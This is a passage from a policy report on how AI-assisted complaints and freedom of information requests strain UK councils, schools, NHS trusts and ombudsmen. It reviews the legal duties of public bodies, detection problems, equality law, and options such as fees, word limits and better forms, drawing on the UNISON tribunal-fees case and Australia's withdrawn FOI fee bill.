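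Most schools have no complaints team, so the extra work usually falls to a headteacher or another senior member of staff, who investigates in time meant for running the school. In Tes' *Schools face 'unsustainable' rise in AI-generated complaints* (2025), leaders of academy trusts, which run groups of state schools, said they were receiving more of these complaints and had to devote more staff time to them. Claire Pannell, general counsel of Anthem Schools Trust, which runs 15 schools, said complaints citing legislation that doesn't exist take extra time to unpick. Other complaints rely on out-of-date policies or muddle the law on safeguarding. A school can't simply set those aside, because a badly explained worry about a child's safety may still be real.

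Schools would spend some of this time even without chatbots, because parents have often fallen out with the school before they use one. In a poll of 2,000 parents cited by Schools Week, more than a quarter thought relations between parents and schools had broken down.

NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, receive complaints that are dozens of pages long and contain inaccurate legal arguments and invented information, according to HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints*. Even a short hospital complaint can take a lot of staff time to investigate, because a complaints officer may need clinicians to explain what happened. If an invented detail concerns a patient's treatment rather than a court case, a doctor or nurse may also have to check it against the notes.

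MPs' offices do not appear to have published any measurements of the work AI-assisted complaints create. When a constituent writes about a department, the MP's caseworker may have to understand the letter before forwarding it, and then an official has to answer it. Under the MP filter, at least two people would read a four-page chatbot-written complaint about a delayed passport before any ombudsman's investigation began.

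These accounts agree, but they are impressions of how much work complaints involve. Staff probably remember the complaint that took up a week better than ten clear ones that a chatbot may also have drafted. The law firms that describe the burden also sell advice on handling it. A council could get better evidence from a fairly simple study, recording the minutes its staff spend on each step of a few hundred complaints, along with each complaint's length and number of legal references. This would show whether longer letters take longer to handle, even if the council didn't know which ones a chatbot had drafted.

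Herefordshire Council's *Annual Review of the Council's Information Requests & Complaints 2026* (2026) records 922 FOI requests and 247 requests for environmental information in 2025-26, with an overall response rate of 97% against a target of 95%. The rate suggests that people were getting answers, but it does not measure how much overtime staff worked or what other work they neglected to provide them. It also concerns information requests, which may be easier to answer than complaints.

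### Who pays when the budget is fixed?

Complainants pay no fee, so a public body gets no extra money when complaints increase. If managers cannot hire, existing staff are usually the first affected, and they work longer or leave other work undone. A survey of school leaders by Browne Jacobson found a sharp rise in both AI-generated complaints and staff departures. The two may be connected, but teachers also leave because of pay and workload, and the survey finding both does not show that one caused the other.

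Taxpayers pay if the body hires more people, or if the work displaces other work they fund. Stockport Council's *Using AI to contact the council* tells residents that overly complex requests add to the burden on public bodies and the cost to the taxpayer. In social housing, landlords' subscriptions fund the Housing Ombudsman, so tenants may eventually pay some of the cost of its growing caseload through their rents.

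Other complainants wait longer. If the invented team still has only 300 staff hours a month, at 4.5 hours per complaint it can finish about 67 complaints while 133 arrive. After three months, 200 complaints are waiting, which is three months' work. Somebody who then sends a clear 140-word letter waits behind them. A real team would probably shorten its investigations or borrow staff before the queue got that long, but those measures also have drawbacks.

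Barnet Council tells residents that it may need more time to understand AI-assisted complaints, and that this will delay its reply beyond the published timetable. An officer who spends an extra 90 minutes on one complaint has 90 minutes less for others, so some people who didn't use AI, especially older people, will also wait longer.

Sometimes everyone who makes a request waits slightly longer. In October 2026 a report to Ceredigion's cabinet set out an increase in the time allowed for acknowledging FOI requests, from two working days to five. According to Wallace, the council wanted more time to co-ordinate its answers when many people ask about the same high-profile issue. The council did not attribute the change to AI, but chatbots make it easier for many people to write at once.

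Councils can reduce the harm by taking urgent cases first. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman tells them to consider whether a complainant is vulnerable or at risk when they decide which complaints to answer early. This works only if the officer can see the risk. Barnet warns that AI can mask people's vulnerabilities, so a frightened tenant may send a composed, formal letter that looks no more urgent than the others, and she could wait longer than if she had written a worse letter herself.

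Ombudsmen also have queues. In 2002-03 the Local Government Ombudsman took an average of 14.3 weeks to consider a case, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament. About half of the 18,376 complaints it decided that year were premature, outside its powers or ones it chose not to pursue, so the average includes both quick refusals and investigations that probably took much longer. Sorting out complaints that had come too early or to the wrong place was therefore already a large part of the work two decades before chatbots.

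In 2025-26 the same office, now the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, received 5,619 more complaints than it decided. At that year's pace of about 423 decisions a week, those complaints amount to about 13 weeks' work. The previous year's gap was 1,113 complaints, or about three weeks' work. These figures estimate unfinished work rather than waiting time, since the ombudsman may respond quickly to a complaint it can reject on sight, while one that needs an investigator takes much longer. The figures also don't show how much of the queue is due to AI.

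### Savings, and the cost of complaints nobody made

A chatbot can also save the receiving body time. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* tells agencies that AI can help people write clearer complaints, which makes it easier to understand the problem and help. The head of the Property Ombudsman, Lesley Horton, sees a benefit when tenants use AI to communicate clearly, according to PayProp's *Agencies face rising tide of AI-generated complaints* (2026). Nobody seems to have measured these savings either. Staff may also overlook them, because they have no reason to suspect that a clear, short letter was written with a chatbot.

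Suppose Dennis had written by hand, left out the dates, and mixed his bin complaint with a dispute about a hedge. An officer might need two phone calls and a second search of the records, and spend four hours on the complaint. If a chatbot's clear draft cuts that to three, the council saves an hour. A bloated draft takes an hour and a half longer to handle than a clear letter. On these invented figures, the time saved by three improved letters equals the extra time taken by two bloated ones. The effect of chatbots on a council's workload therefore depends partly on how people use them, and Dennis needed only a few more minutes to get the better draft.

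When people don't complain, the consequences are harder to see because they don't appear in a complaints team's budget. Some parents who had a bad time at school themselves are reluctant to complain in person, and AI can make them more confident about their writing, one interviewee told Tes. When such parents stayed silent, the school saved a few hours, but their children may have gone without support. If Maria had given up after her landlord's first letter, the landlord would have avoided an inspection, but the mould would have kept growing near a child with asthma. The later repair might have cost more, and the NHS might have had to treat him.

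One complaint can also save work on many others. Dennis's council marked his four reports as resolved when nobody had solved the problem. If staff are closing other residents' reports this way, an officer who notices the pattern through Dennis's complaint can prevent dozens of repeat calls. A team three months behind is less likely to notice it.

The invented team's workload grew by 300 hours a month. The additional complaints would have added about 100 of those hours even if each had still taken three hours, and some of that time would go on putting real faults right. The other 200 hours come from complaints taking longer than that. If a chatbot's padding and false citations are the reason, those 200 hours help nobody, including the people who sent the letters.

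## What must a public body do with an AI-assisted submission, and what may it refuse?

A public body has to treat an AI-assisted submission much as it would treat one the person wrote alone. The clearest official rule on this concerns freedom of information (FOI) requests. On 6 May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates FOI in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, published guidance for authorities whose staff had reported longer and more complicated requests. Deborah Clark, a manager at the ICO, said in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that the guidance "does not change the law or create new requirements".

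Using AI does not in itself make a request invalid, according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator compares chatbots with social media, which people can now use to send valid requests even though Parliament did not have it in mind when it passed the Freedom of Information Act in 2000. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *New measure aims to protect FOI rights from danger of ‘AI overload’* (2026) cites an ICO poll estimate that AI tools had suggested about one in eight recent requests.

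### One FOI request, section by section

Dennis, the invented complainant with the missed bins, now wants to know how many doorstep collections the council missed in his ward last year. His chatbot writes a three-page request for "all information relating to waste operations since 2015", including the emails of 40 staff, and cites an ICO decision that does not exist.

The caseworker starts with section 8 of the Act, which sets the conditions for a valid request. The request must be in writing, give the requester's real name and an address for the reply, and describe the information wanted. Dennis's request meets these conditions. The ICO points staff to its section 8 guidance if they suspect that someone is using AI to send requests under false names, or that a bot is sending requests with no human involvement. Dennis typed a prompt and sent the result himself, which the ICO treats as an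 ordinary use of technology.

The invented decision doesn't make the request invalid either, since people also get the law wrong without AI. The caseworker may politely tell Dennis that the decision does not exist, or that AI seems to have complicated his request. If he objects, she can send him the ICO's guidance, which recommends such corrections. The ICO also wants authorities to train staff to challenge false statements confidently. Trained staff can do this faster, but someone still has to search for the decision.

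If the caseworker can't tell what Dennis wants, she should ask him promptly. mySociety points out that asking for clarification restarts the 20 working days for a reply. If the request arrived on Monday 2 November 2026 and Dennis clarified it on Monday 16 November, the reply would be due on 14 December instead of 30 November. A request can be very broad but still clear, such as "All emails of these 40 people about waste", and the caseworker has to deal with that kind under the cost limit.

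Section 12 lets an authority refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. The ICO's *Requests where the cost of compliance exceeds the appropriate limit (section 12)* gives the limit as £600 for central government, legislatures and the armed forces, and £450 for every other authority, including councils. Staff time counts at £25 an hour, whatever the authority actually pays, so the limits equal 24 and 18 hours of work. If each of the 40 mailboxes took half an hour to search, the search would take 20 hours and cost £500, so the council could refuse.

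Tribunals have held that an authority cannot use section 12 without an estimate, and that the estimate must be "sensible, realistic and supported by cogent evidence". To produce one, the caseworker could time a search of three or four mailboxes.

The time she spent reading Dennis's three pages does not count, and neither does time spent looking for an invented decision. Regulations allow an authority to count only four activities: finding out whether it holds the information, locating it, retrieving it, and extracting it from a document. The ICO also rules out time spent deciding whether an exemption applies or blacking out exempt passages. In a 2021 case, a tribunal refused to let the Home Office count the hours it needed to put data into spreadsheets and write explanatory notes. An authority therefore cannot use the limit to refuse a ten-page request for one easily found document.

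Section 12 gives some protection against requests that a chatbot has split up. An authority can add together the costs of requests for the same or similar information if they arrive within 60 consecutive working days from one person or from people acting together. If a council receives a request that would cost £300 to answer, and a month later the same person sends a £200 request on the same subject, it can refuse the second because the £500 total exceeds the limit. Unrelated requests each have their own limit, even if they arrive in one letter. If a chatbot put ten unrelated requests into one email, each needing 15 hours' work, section 12 would not apply to any of them, although together they would take 150 hours.

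Under section 16 the authority also has to give requesters reasonable advice and assistance. So when the caseworker refuses Dennis's request on cost, she should explain where the 20 hours come from and suggest a narrower request, such as one for the monthly number of missed doorstep collections in his ward, which is what he originally wanted. The ICO advises authorities not to search up to the cost limit and send whatever they have found, because the requester might have preferred a different part of the information. In *Dealing with AI-assisted FOIA requests*, Leiu links the polite correction of legal errors to the duty to advise and assist.

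Section 14 is the last resort. It covers vexatious requests and repeated ones. The ICO lists five circumstances in which an authority may consider using it:

- The request is excessively burdensome, but the section 12 limit does not cover the burden.
- Someone keeps asking, with AI's help, for much the same information.
- Someone uses AI to send requests whose only purpose is to disrupt the authority's work or strain its resources.
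- Someone uses AI to go on pursuing a matter after the authority has said that it considers it closed.
- A group running a campaign uses AI to send large numbers of related requests.

The list is not exhaustive, and an authority still has to justify each refusal. In each of these circumstances, the problem is the burden, the repetition or the purpose, and the authority could object to the same conduct from someone who did not use AI.

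The first circumstance partly fills the gap that section 12 leaves. If checking and redacting documents would place what the ICO calls a "grossly oppressive burden" on an authority, it can consider whether the request is vexatious. Reading time could presumably count too. An hour spent reading Dennis's letter would fall far short of that standard, but the email with ten unrelated requests might meet it.

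A public body needs to take the most care when it refuses requests on the ground that they are part of a campaign. Fifty near-identical requests about a library closure used to be good evidence that somebody had organised them, but residents who have never met might now get similar wording from the same chatbot. A council therefore needs better evidence of co-ordination than matching phrases.

The guidance also applies to the authority's own chatbots. If staff use AI for work, people can request both the prompts and the output. The authority can't withhold a chatbot's answer just because it is inaccurate, but it should explain any doubts about the answer's accuracy.

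People who ask for their own records are usually making a request under data protection law, not FOI law. An organisation can refuse such a request if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", which the law firm Slaughter and May considers a slightly higher bar than the test for vexatious FOI requests. A council should therefore not assume that grounds for refusing Dennis's bin request would also justify refusing him his own file.

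### What the regulators tell requesters

The ICO offers authorities text for their websites that lists four checks to make before sending an AI-assisted request: the request should ask only for information the person really wants, be short and focused, contain no obvious factual errors, and have an appropriate tone. Stockport Council's warning about the cost to the taxpayer closely follows this text. Authorities can publish the advice, but people who ignore it still have a right to an answer.

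The Scottish Information Commissioner likewise advises people to keep requests simple and check what the AI has written. *FOI and AI* (2026), by the law firm Morton Fraser MacRoberts (MFMac), suggests that authorities send this advice to people whose requests need narrowing. In July the Commissioner was still preparing separate guidance for public bodies.

The Scottish Information Commissioner, David Hamilton, has gone further than the ICO in limiting appeals to his own office. Appeals rose from 593 in 2024-25 to 1,084 in 2025-26. In one two-month period, 120 came from two people. There was evidence that AI had generated all 120, and the office closed them before they reached investigation. Since June 2026 the office has been able to limit a person to five appeals under investigation at a time. Further appeals wait until an earlier one closes, and staff ask the person which ones matter most.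 The Commissioner describes the limit as a discretionary measure for cases where a pattern of appeals threatens the whole system. The office had not used this power when it announced the change.

### Complaints: two codes and one important difference

No single Act governs complaints the way the Freedom of Information Act governs information requests. The main rules for social landlords and English councils are two codes with the same timetable.

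| | Social landlords | Councils in England |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code | Housing Ombudsman | Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman |
| Force | Compulsory since 1 April 2024 | Guidance |
| Deadlines | 5 working days to acknowledge each stage, then 10 to answer stage 1 or 20 to answer stage 2; the time to answer can double in complex cases | The same |
| What a stage 1 answer covers | Every point in the agreed or stated definition of the complaint | Every point in the complaint |

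The last row matters most for a long AI-assisted complaint. The Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code* requires a landlord to set out at the start what it understands the complaint to be and what the resident wants (the "complaint definition"), and to ask about anything unclear. Its answer must then address every point in that definition. If Maria's chatbot had written ten pages about mould, the landlord could define the complaint as three issues, check them with her and answer them, but it could not use the definition to drop an issue she still cared about.

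Defining the complaint clearly at acknowledgement is the best tool the Code offers landlords for handling a rambling complaint, but many have not written this step properly into their policies. The Housing Ombudsman's *Learning from* (2026), which covers 364 policy reviews over two years, identifies this as a common weakness.

The council code has no such definition at stage 1, so on its wording an officer should address every point in Dennis's 1,100 words. But the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's guide for complaint managers allows a proportionate answer. A small fault with little effect may need only an explanation of the law and the council's usual process. At stage 2, a council that is satisfied with its first answer may simply confirm it. In rare cases, where the officer has tried to clarify the complaint and still can't tell what it is about, the council may close stage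 1 for lack of information, but it must tell the person about stage 2.

Some councils want more time than this. Croydon Council tells residents that if it needs longer to understand an AI-assisted complaint, the formal procedure and timescale will not begin until it has resolved the matter. This resembles the FOI rule on clarification but fits poorly with the complaints code, which gives councils five days from receipt to log and acknowledge a complaint. The code allows an extension for complex complaints, but the council should give its reasons and the ombudsman's contact details. A council might be able to defend departing from guidance, but it has much less room to do so when its own tenants complain about their housing, because the compulsory code then applies.

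Croydon may also write its own concise statement of the complaint and ask the resident to approve it. This is the better of its two ideas because it gives the officer a manageable list and the resident a chance to correct it.

Neither code makes AI use a reason to reject a complaint. The acceptable exclusions in the Housing Ombudsman's Code include problems more than 12 months old, matters already in court and matters the landlord has already considered. Landlords may add other fair and reasonable exclusions, but they must consider each complaint individually and may not apply a blanket exclusion. If the ombudsman thinks a refusal is unfair, it can tell the landlord to take the complaint.

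### When persistence becomes unreasonable

Both ombudsmen let an organisation restrict people whose conduct gets in the way of its work. A chatbot makes easy several of the examples in the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Managing unreasonable actions by complainants*: sending detailed letters every few days and demanding immediate replies, resubmitting the same complaint with small variations, and insisting on answers to many detailed but unimportant questions.

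A single long complaint is none of these. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman distinguishes people who are persistent, often legitimately, from those who are unreasonably persistent, and accepts that there is no universal measure. Its examples of unreasonable behaviour include giving false information. A resident who cites a case invented by a chatbot, believing it is real, has made a mistake, and it would be harsh to restrict her contact before telling her that the case is false.

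Before restricting contact, a council should ask whether something else explains the behaviour, such as an unmet communication need. Someone may send five versions of a complaint because they did not understand the first reply. The Housing Ombudsman's Code requires landlords to have evidence for any restriction, keep it proportionate and review it regularly.

### What the ombudsmen say about AI

The ombudsmen who have published advice accept AI-assisted complaints but prefer plainer ones. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Using AI to help write your complaint* (2026) gives five prompts for tasks such as putting events in order and describing their effect on daily life. It tells people to replace names and NHS numbers with placeholders while drafting, and not to ask AI for legal arguments or formal legal language. Elsewhere, the same ombudsman warns that AI text may lengthen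 its review or lead it to ask the person to resubmit the complaint.

The advice to leave out the law works well for complaints to an ombudsman, whose investigators already know the rules, but less well for a first letter to a landlord. Maria's strongest request, for an inspection within ten working days, rested on a legal right that her landlord had not mentioned.

In *Using AI*, the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman accepts that AI can help people put their concerns into words, particularly "if writing is difficult", but warns that it can change the focus of a complaint or add law that doesn't apply in Scotland. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman has launched an AI assistant to answer questions about its service, but does not appear to have published advice on AI-written complaints. Richard Blakeway, the Housing Ombudsman, has written that referrals rose sharply in August and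 that he has heard residents may be using AI to escalate complaints (Blakeway, in *Will complaint-handling be one of the first social landlord services exposed*).

Some bodies explicitly promise equal treatment. Stockport NHS Foundation Trust's *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to help write a complaint* tells patients that the trust will not reject a complaint or treat it differently because they used AI, and Bradford Council makes a similar promise. In the private sector, Lesley Horton of the Property Ombudsman has ruled out making people declare AI use, according to The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*. She pointed out that her codes bind agents, not the people who complain about them.

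### Courts and tribunals

Courts can control the documents submitted to them much more firmly than councils can, but the main reform proposals in England and Wales leave out people without lawyers. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, set up a working group in 2025 to consider whether lawyers need rules on using AI to prepare court documents. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), proposed that lawyers should not have to declare uses such as transcription and spell checking.

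The consultation closed on 14 April 2026, and the final report was expected later that year, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*. The consultation did not cover AI use by litigants in person. Local Government Lawyer's *Court documents and AI* suggests that this may need separate consideration, and the law firm Pinsent Masons also thinks it may need attention later. Starting with lawyers makes some sense because they already answer to regulators. But the proposals leave out people without lawyers, who may depend on AI most, even though the interim report recognised that AI could help them prepare claims and witness statements.

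A litigant in person must therefore follow the ordinary rules. In the civil courts of England and Wales, people sign a statement of truth on their claim and witness statement, and anyone who signs without honestly believing the contents risks proceedings for contempt. Saying that a chatbot wrote the document is no defence if the person knew it was false. Page limits apply whether or not the person used a chatbot. The October 2025 guidance for judges suggests that if a document looks AI-written, a judge can ask the litigant about it, including what checks they made, and remind them that they are responsible for what they submit. Fictitious citations can lead to the penalties described earlier.

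### Why a body should not sort submissions by how they look

A complaints team could fairly put AI-written letters in a slower queue only if it could recognise them reliably. Ombudsman Western Australia lists some signs of AI writing: very formal or legal language, a rigid structure, repeated phrases, long sentences, and laws with no clear connection to the problem. But a letter from a retired solicitor, a tenant who copied a charity's template, or someone who learned formal English from a textbook could also show most of these signs.

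A related problem is that detection software flags some complaints written without AI. Suppose a council receives 1,000 complaints, 160 of them AI-assisted, and buys a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These rates are hypothetical and fairly generous to the detector. It flags 144 AI-assisted complaints and 42 others, so nearly one in four of the people it sends to the slow queue did not use AI.

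The program that Shin and colleagues used on American complaints very rarely mistook complaints from before ChatGPT for AI writing. But the researchers were comparing large groups and could set aside every complaint that scored between 5% and 99%, whereas a council has to answer those complaints too. In many complaints, a person also wrote the account and a chatbot tidied the grammar, and no score can show which facts came from the person and which from the chatbot.

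Even a perfect AI detector would be a poor way to sort complaints. A chatbot wrote both of Dennis's drafts, one with 1,100 words of accusations and the other with 140 words of dated facts. A rule against AI would delay both equally, although the second is quicker to handle than most letters people write on their own. Officers can tell whether a complaint is unclear or repetitive by reading it.

Equality law is another reason for caution. Some people use a chatbot because a disability, such as dyslexia or the effects of a stroke, makes writing hard. In England, Wales and Scotland, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments where their usual way of working puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. When providing services, they must consider this in advance, without waiting to be asked. Northern Ireland has separate equality laws with similar duties.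 A ban on AI-assisted complaints could take away the tool that lets these people complain, and putting such complaints in a slower queue would penalise them for using it.

The Act protects people with limited English less directly. It does not list language as a protected characteristic, but it does list race, which includes nationality and ethnic or national origins. A rule that applies to everyone can still be indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the body can show it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Keeping a complaints service running is a legitimate aim, but a council would struggle to show that it needed to penalise AI use when it could ask for a summary instead.

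Lawyers at the firm Sharpe Pritchard, writing in Local Government Lawyer, are more open to controls. They mention AI identification tools, declarations of AI use and word limits as measures that organisations may have considered, and think targeted policies may be proportionate where the lack of them would harm a council's resources. They also warn that a council could be acting unfairly if it uses AI tools inconsistently or without telling people, because a published procedure can give people a right to expect that the council will follow it. A declaration would avoid guesswork about AI use, but it would rely on people being honest, and the council would still have to decide what to do with the answer.

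Even a polite request to rewrite a complaint can be a barrier. Barnet Council may ask for a shorter version of an AI-assisted complaint, although it acknowledges that not everyone feels confident writing things down. A man who used a chatbot because a stroke has affected his writing may be unable to shorten his complaint without using it again. A complaints officer could phone him instead, or write the summary and read it back for his approval.

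## Which responses reduce the strain without shutting people out?

A public body can't refuse a complaint just because a chatbot wrote it, but it can change how people submit complaints, how staff handle them and how often people have reason to complain. Governments had responded in 56% of the 84 possible surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small steps such as advice on using AI. They brought in AI tools in 21 cases, made submitting harder in 14 and redesigned part of the service in 13.

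A public body first needs to know whether it is getting too many submissions or submissions that are too long. A fee reduces the number but doesn't stop someone who pays it from sending ten pages, while a word limit shortens each complaint but may not reduce how many arrive. The timings in this table are rough estimates and assume that no new Act of Parliament is needed.

| Response | Fewer submissions? | Shorter submissions? | How soon it can start | Who may lose out |
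|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Yes, often sharply | No | Months | People with little money or a small claim |
| Word or page limit | No | Yes | Weeks | People with complicated cases or difficulty writing |
| Identity check | Some, mainly automated or under false names | No | Months to years | People without documents, whistleblowers |
| Cap per person | Yes, from the heaviest users | No | Weeks | People with several genuine disputes |
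| More staff | No | No | Months | Nobody |
| Form with set questions | No | Yes | Weeks | People who can't use it, if it is the only route |
| AI tools for staff | No | No | Months | People whose case the tool misreads |
| Early settlement | Fewer follow-ups and escalations | Yes, if it ends the correspondence | Weeks to months | Nobody, if staff also fix the cause |
| Publishing information | Fewer information requests | No | Weeks to months | Nobody |
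| Better first decisions | Yes | No | Often years | Nobody |

Schmitz and colleagues also list the option of making success less valuable, for example by cutting entitlements. For complaints, that would mean offering less redress to people a public body has wronged.

### What happened when employment tribunals charged fees

The best British evidence on fees comes from employment tribunals, where workers bring claims against employers. Claims were free until 29 July 2013, when the government introduced one fee to start a claim and another before the hearing. Together they came to £390 for a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for unfair dismissal or discrimination. The government wanted users to pay more of the tribunals' costs, and hoped that fees would encourage early settlements and discourage weak claims.

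*R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court judgment that ended employment tribunal fees, reports that claims fell by 66% to 70% and stayed down. The Ministry of Justice thought the improving economy would have reduced individual claims by only about 8%. It had forecast a much smaller fall from the fees. Its more pessimistic assumption was that each £100 of fee would reduce claims by 5%, so a £390 fee would have cut them by about a fifth.

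The fees did not filter out weak claims. A consistently smaller share of claims succeeded after 2013 than before, and the government accepted that there was no basis to conclude that only stronger cases were going ahead. The fees did deter small claims. Before the fees, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards of less than £3,000, compared with only 8% by 2015-16. A worker owed £500 has less reason to risk £390 than one owed £20,000, however strong the case.

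The fees did not bring earlier settlements either. The conciliation service Acas settled 33% of claims in the year before the fees began, 8% in 2014-15 and 31% in 2015-16. Some employers apparently put off negotiating to see whether the worker would pay the fee. The government had expected to recover about a third of the tribunals' costs, but after discounts for people on low incomes it recovered 13%. Far fewer people got those discounts than it had predicted, partly because a couple with £3,000 in savings did not qualify however little they earned.

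UNISON, a trade union, challenged the fees, and in July 2017 seven Supreme Court judges unanimously struck them down. Lord Reed, who gave the main judgment, said that Parliament's laws become "a dead letter" if people cannot go to court to enforce them. Even workers who never bring a claim benefit from tribunals, because their employers know they could. The government had treated tribunals as a service that benefits only its users, and had set the fees without considering this wider value.

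The court then asked whether there was a real risk that the fees would effectively prevent people from getting justice. It did not need conclusive proof, or a witness who had been unable to pay. It inferred from the large and lasting fall in claims that a significant number of people must have found the fees unaffordable. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, argued that families could save up. The government calculated that a couple with two children, with both parents working full-time on the minimum wage, could afford £390 if they spent nothing on clothes, personal goods or social activities for about a month. The court held that a fee is not affordable if people on low to middle incomes have to give up ordinary, reasonable spending to pay it.

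Even an affordable fee can stop people from bringing a claim if it makes the claim pointless. No sensible person would pay £390 to pursue £500 unless they were almost certain to win and be paid, and only about half of successful claimants received their full award. The government also failed to show that it needed fees this high. Lower fees might have deterred fewer people and raised as much money.

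The judges also found the fees indirectly discriminatory, and UNISON expected the government to refund more than £27 million, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Union wins Supreme Court battle over imposition of fees in employment tribunals* (2017). A later plan for a £55 fee lapsed when the government changed in July 2024, the Law Gazette reported. In October 2025 David Lammy, the Justice Secretary, promised to keep employment tribunals free, according to the Law Gazette (2025).

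The ruling concerns courts and tribunals, so it would not automatically make a fee for complaining to a council unlawful. The evidence about how people respond to fees is easier to apply to complaints. Dennis wanted an apology, a £40 refund and a reliable bin collection. A £20 fee would have been half the refund he wanted, and he might well have put up with the missed collections instead of complaining.

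### Australia's plan to charge for information requests

In September 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill that would have let it charge for freedom of information requests and for reviews of refusals. It had not set the fee, but intended it to be close to the A$30 to A$57.65 that most states and territories charge. People asking for their own personal information would have paid nothing, and the bill required waivers for financial hardship. *Key issues*, a chapter of a Parliament of Australia committee report on the bill, sets out the arguments.

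Officials said that requests written with AI were often very long, and that staff sometimes had to contact the requester several times to find out what they wanted. They could not say how common this was, because agencies do not have to record it. The better evidence for a fee came from eSafety, the online safety regulator, which saw the requests it received rise by 2,288% in a year. Many came from a campaign that openly aimed to divert its staff from other work, and even a small charge would probably have stopped most of the campaign's requests.

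Opponents replied that a foreign government or a large company could easily pay A$50, while a freelance journalist who needed dozens of documents could not. They also doubted that hardship waivers would be easy to get. Some suggested a nominal fee, just large enough to discourage automated requests.

The bill passed the lower house but never came to a vote in the Senate. The government withdrew it on 5 March 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025). Senator Gallagher said it lacked the Senate's support but that the government remained committed to reform (OpenAustralia, 2026). Britain therefore has no results from the bill to show whether a low fee with exemptions does less harm than the tribunal fees did.

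### Limits on length, identity and number

A word limit takes a few weeks to introduce and costs nothing to run. Courts in England and Wales already limit the length of some documents, and some councils' web forms cap planning comments. A council's 500-word limit on complaints would rule out Dennis's bad draft but easily fit his good one. However, he could ask the chatbot to cut the bad draft to 500 words, and it would still contain the same false accusations. A parent describing three years of missed school support might not be able to fit the facts in, and people who write without a chatbot would find it much harder to shorten their letters.

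The law may also restrict how strictly a body can enforce a length limit. In UNISON, the Supreme Court relied on an earlier case in which the Court of Appeal had rejected a prison rule because it went further than necessary. The rule let staff stop prisoners' letters to solicitors if they were too long. A prisoner's letter to a lawyer has special protection that a complaint about bins lacks, but the case is still a warning against refusing to deal with people because they write at length. A council could reasonably ask for a 300-word summary, let people give it by phone and accept attachments.

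Identity checks reduce the number of requests only where one person is using several names or a bot is sending them by itself, so they would do nothing about a four-page letter from a real resident. The UK's FOI law already requires a real name. Australia's bill would have introduced a similar rule, and critics worried about its effect on whistleblowers. Checking documents would go further, and would exclude people who have no passport or driving licence.

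Technical barriers have similar problems. Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from particular internet addresses. Everyone in a library or shared house may have the same internet address, so blocking one person can block the others. The puzzles websites use to keep out bots no longer work reliably. Dutch lawmakers took a narrower approach and stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations. This removed a commercial reason for sending objections in bulk, and property owners could still object themselves.

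A cap per person is also fairly narrow. The Scottish Information Commissioner's limit of five appeals under investigation at a time affects only people with more than five, and it delays their extra appeals without refusing them. A cap does not help a council that receives one long complaint from each of a thousand residents.

### The case for some friction

A service with no barriers can still shut people out if its queue is long. If two people take up most of an investigator's month, someone waiting for a care assessment has to wait longer. In UNISON, the UK Supreme Court accepted that discouraging frivolous and vexatious cases is a legitimate aim and can improve access to justice overall, but it objected to fees that also stopped people with good claims.

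A barrier to complaining is easiest to defend when it depends on how much a person sends, leaves one ordinary complaint unaffected, and has an exception for urgent cases. The Scottish cap comes close to this. A fee doesn't, because it falls on everyone from the first submission. A complicated form doesn't either. Long forms used to take everyone some effort, but a chatbot user can now finish one in minutes, while an older resident without a chatbot still spends an evening on it.

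mySociety argues that a body with limited capacity should choose openly what to ration by, and make sure the choice fits the purpose of the service. The ICO, for example, gives priority to FOI complaints with more public benefit. The British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly at random among applications that score above a set level, which saves everyone the work of ranking them more finely.

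Open criteria can still produce unfair results. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman uses a "public value model" to decide which cases to prioritise. Two identical complaints may get different answers depending on how busy the office is when each arrives, according to a summary of a parliamentary inquiry in Beyond the Vote's *The work and performance of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026).

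### More staff and better questions

Hiring more staff deters nobody from complaining, but it is slow and expensive. The hypothetical complaints team whose work doubled from 300 to 600 hours a month would need twice as many people. Real budgets grow more slowly. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman asked for £48.5 million to run its service in 2026-27, of which £1.8 million, less than 4%, was for more casework capacity, according to Beyond the Vote's *Main Estimates Memoranda for 2026-27* (2026). Complaints passed to investigation had risen 64% since 2022-23, according to the same request.

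A cheaper option is a good form that asks the four questions Dennis used for his better draft: what happened, what the body did wrong, how this affected the person and what they want. Separate answers should save much of the extra 25 minutes the officer needed to find the grievances in Dennis's long complaint. They also make it easier to spot cases that staff could settle with a phone call.

Councils can encourage the same thing without changing their forms. Dover District Council's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to help write your complaint* gives residents a prompt to copy into a chatbot, with instructions to put events in date order, state clearly the outcome the resident wants, avoid legal terms, and add nothing the resident has not told it. This is more useful than a warning that AI makes mistakes, because residents can act on it at once. Ombudsman Western Australia has added a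 sentence to the top of its form asking people to say what happened in their own words.

The online form used by South Australia's energy and water ombudsman (EWOSA) uses AI to ask follow-up questions when an answer is unclear, according to EWOSA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. A form like this could have asked Dennis for the two missing dates before he pressed send. None of these bodies appears to have published figures on how much staff time the changes save. A form should not be the only way to complain, since some people will need to phone, write or ask somebody else to complain for them.

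The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman has a website chatbot, partly to explain what the ombudsman can and cannot investigate. If the chatbot tells people to finish the council's procedure first, fewer of them should complain to the ombudsman too early. That would save them and the ombudsman some work, provided the chatbot does not wrongly turn away people with valid complaints.

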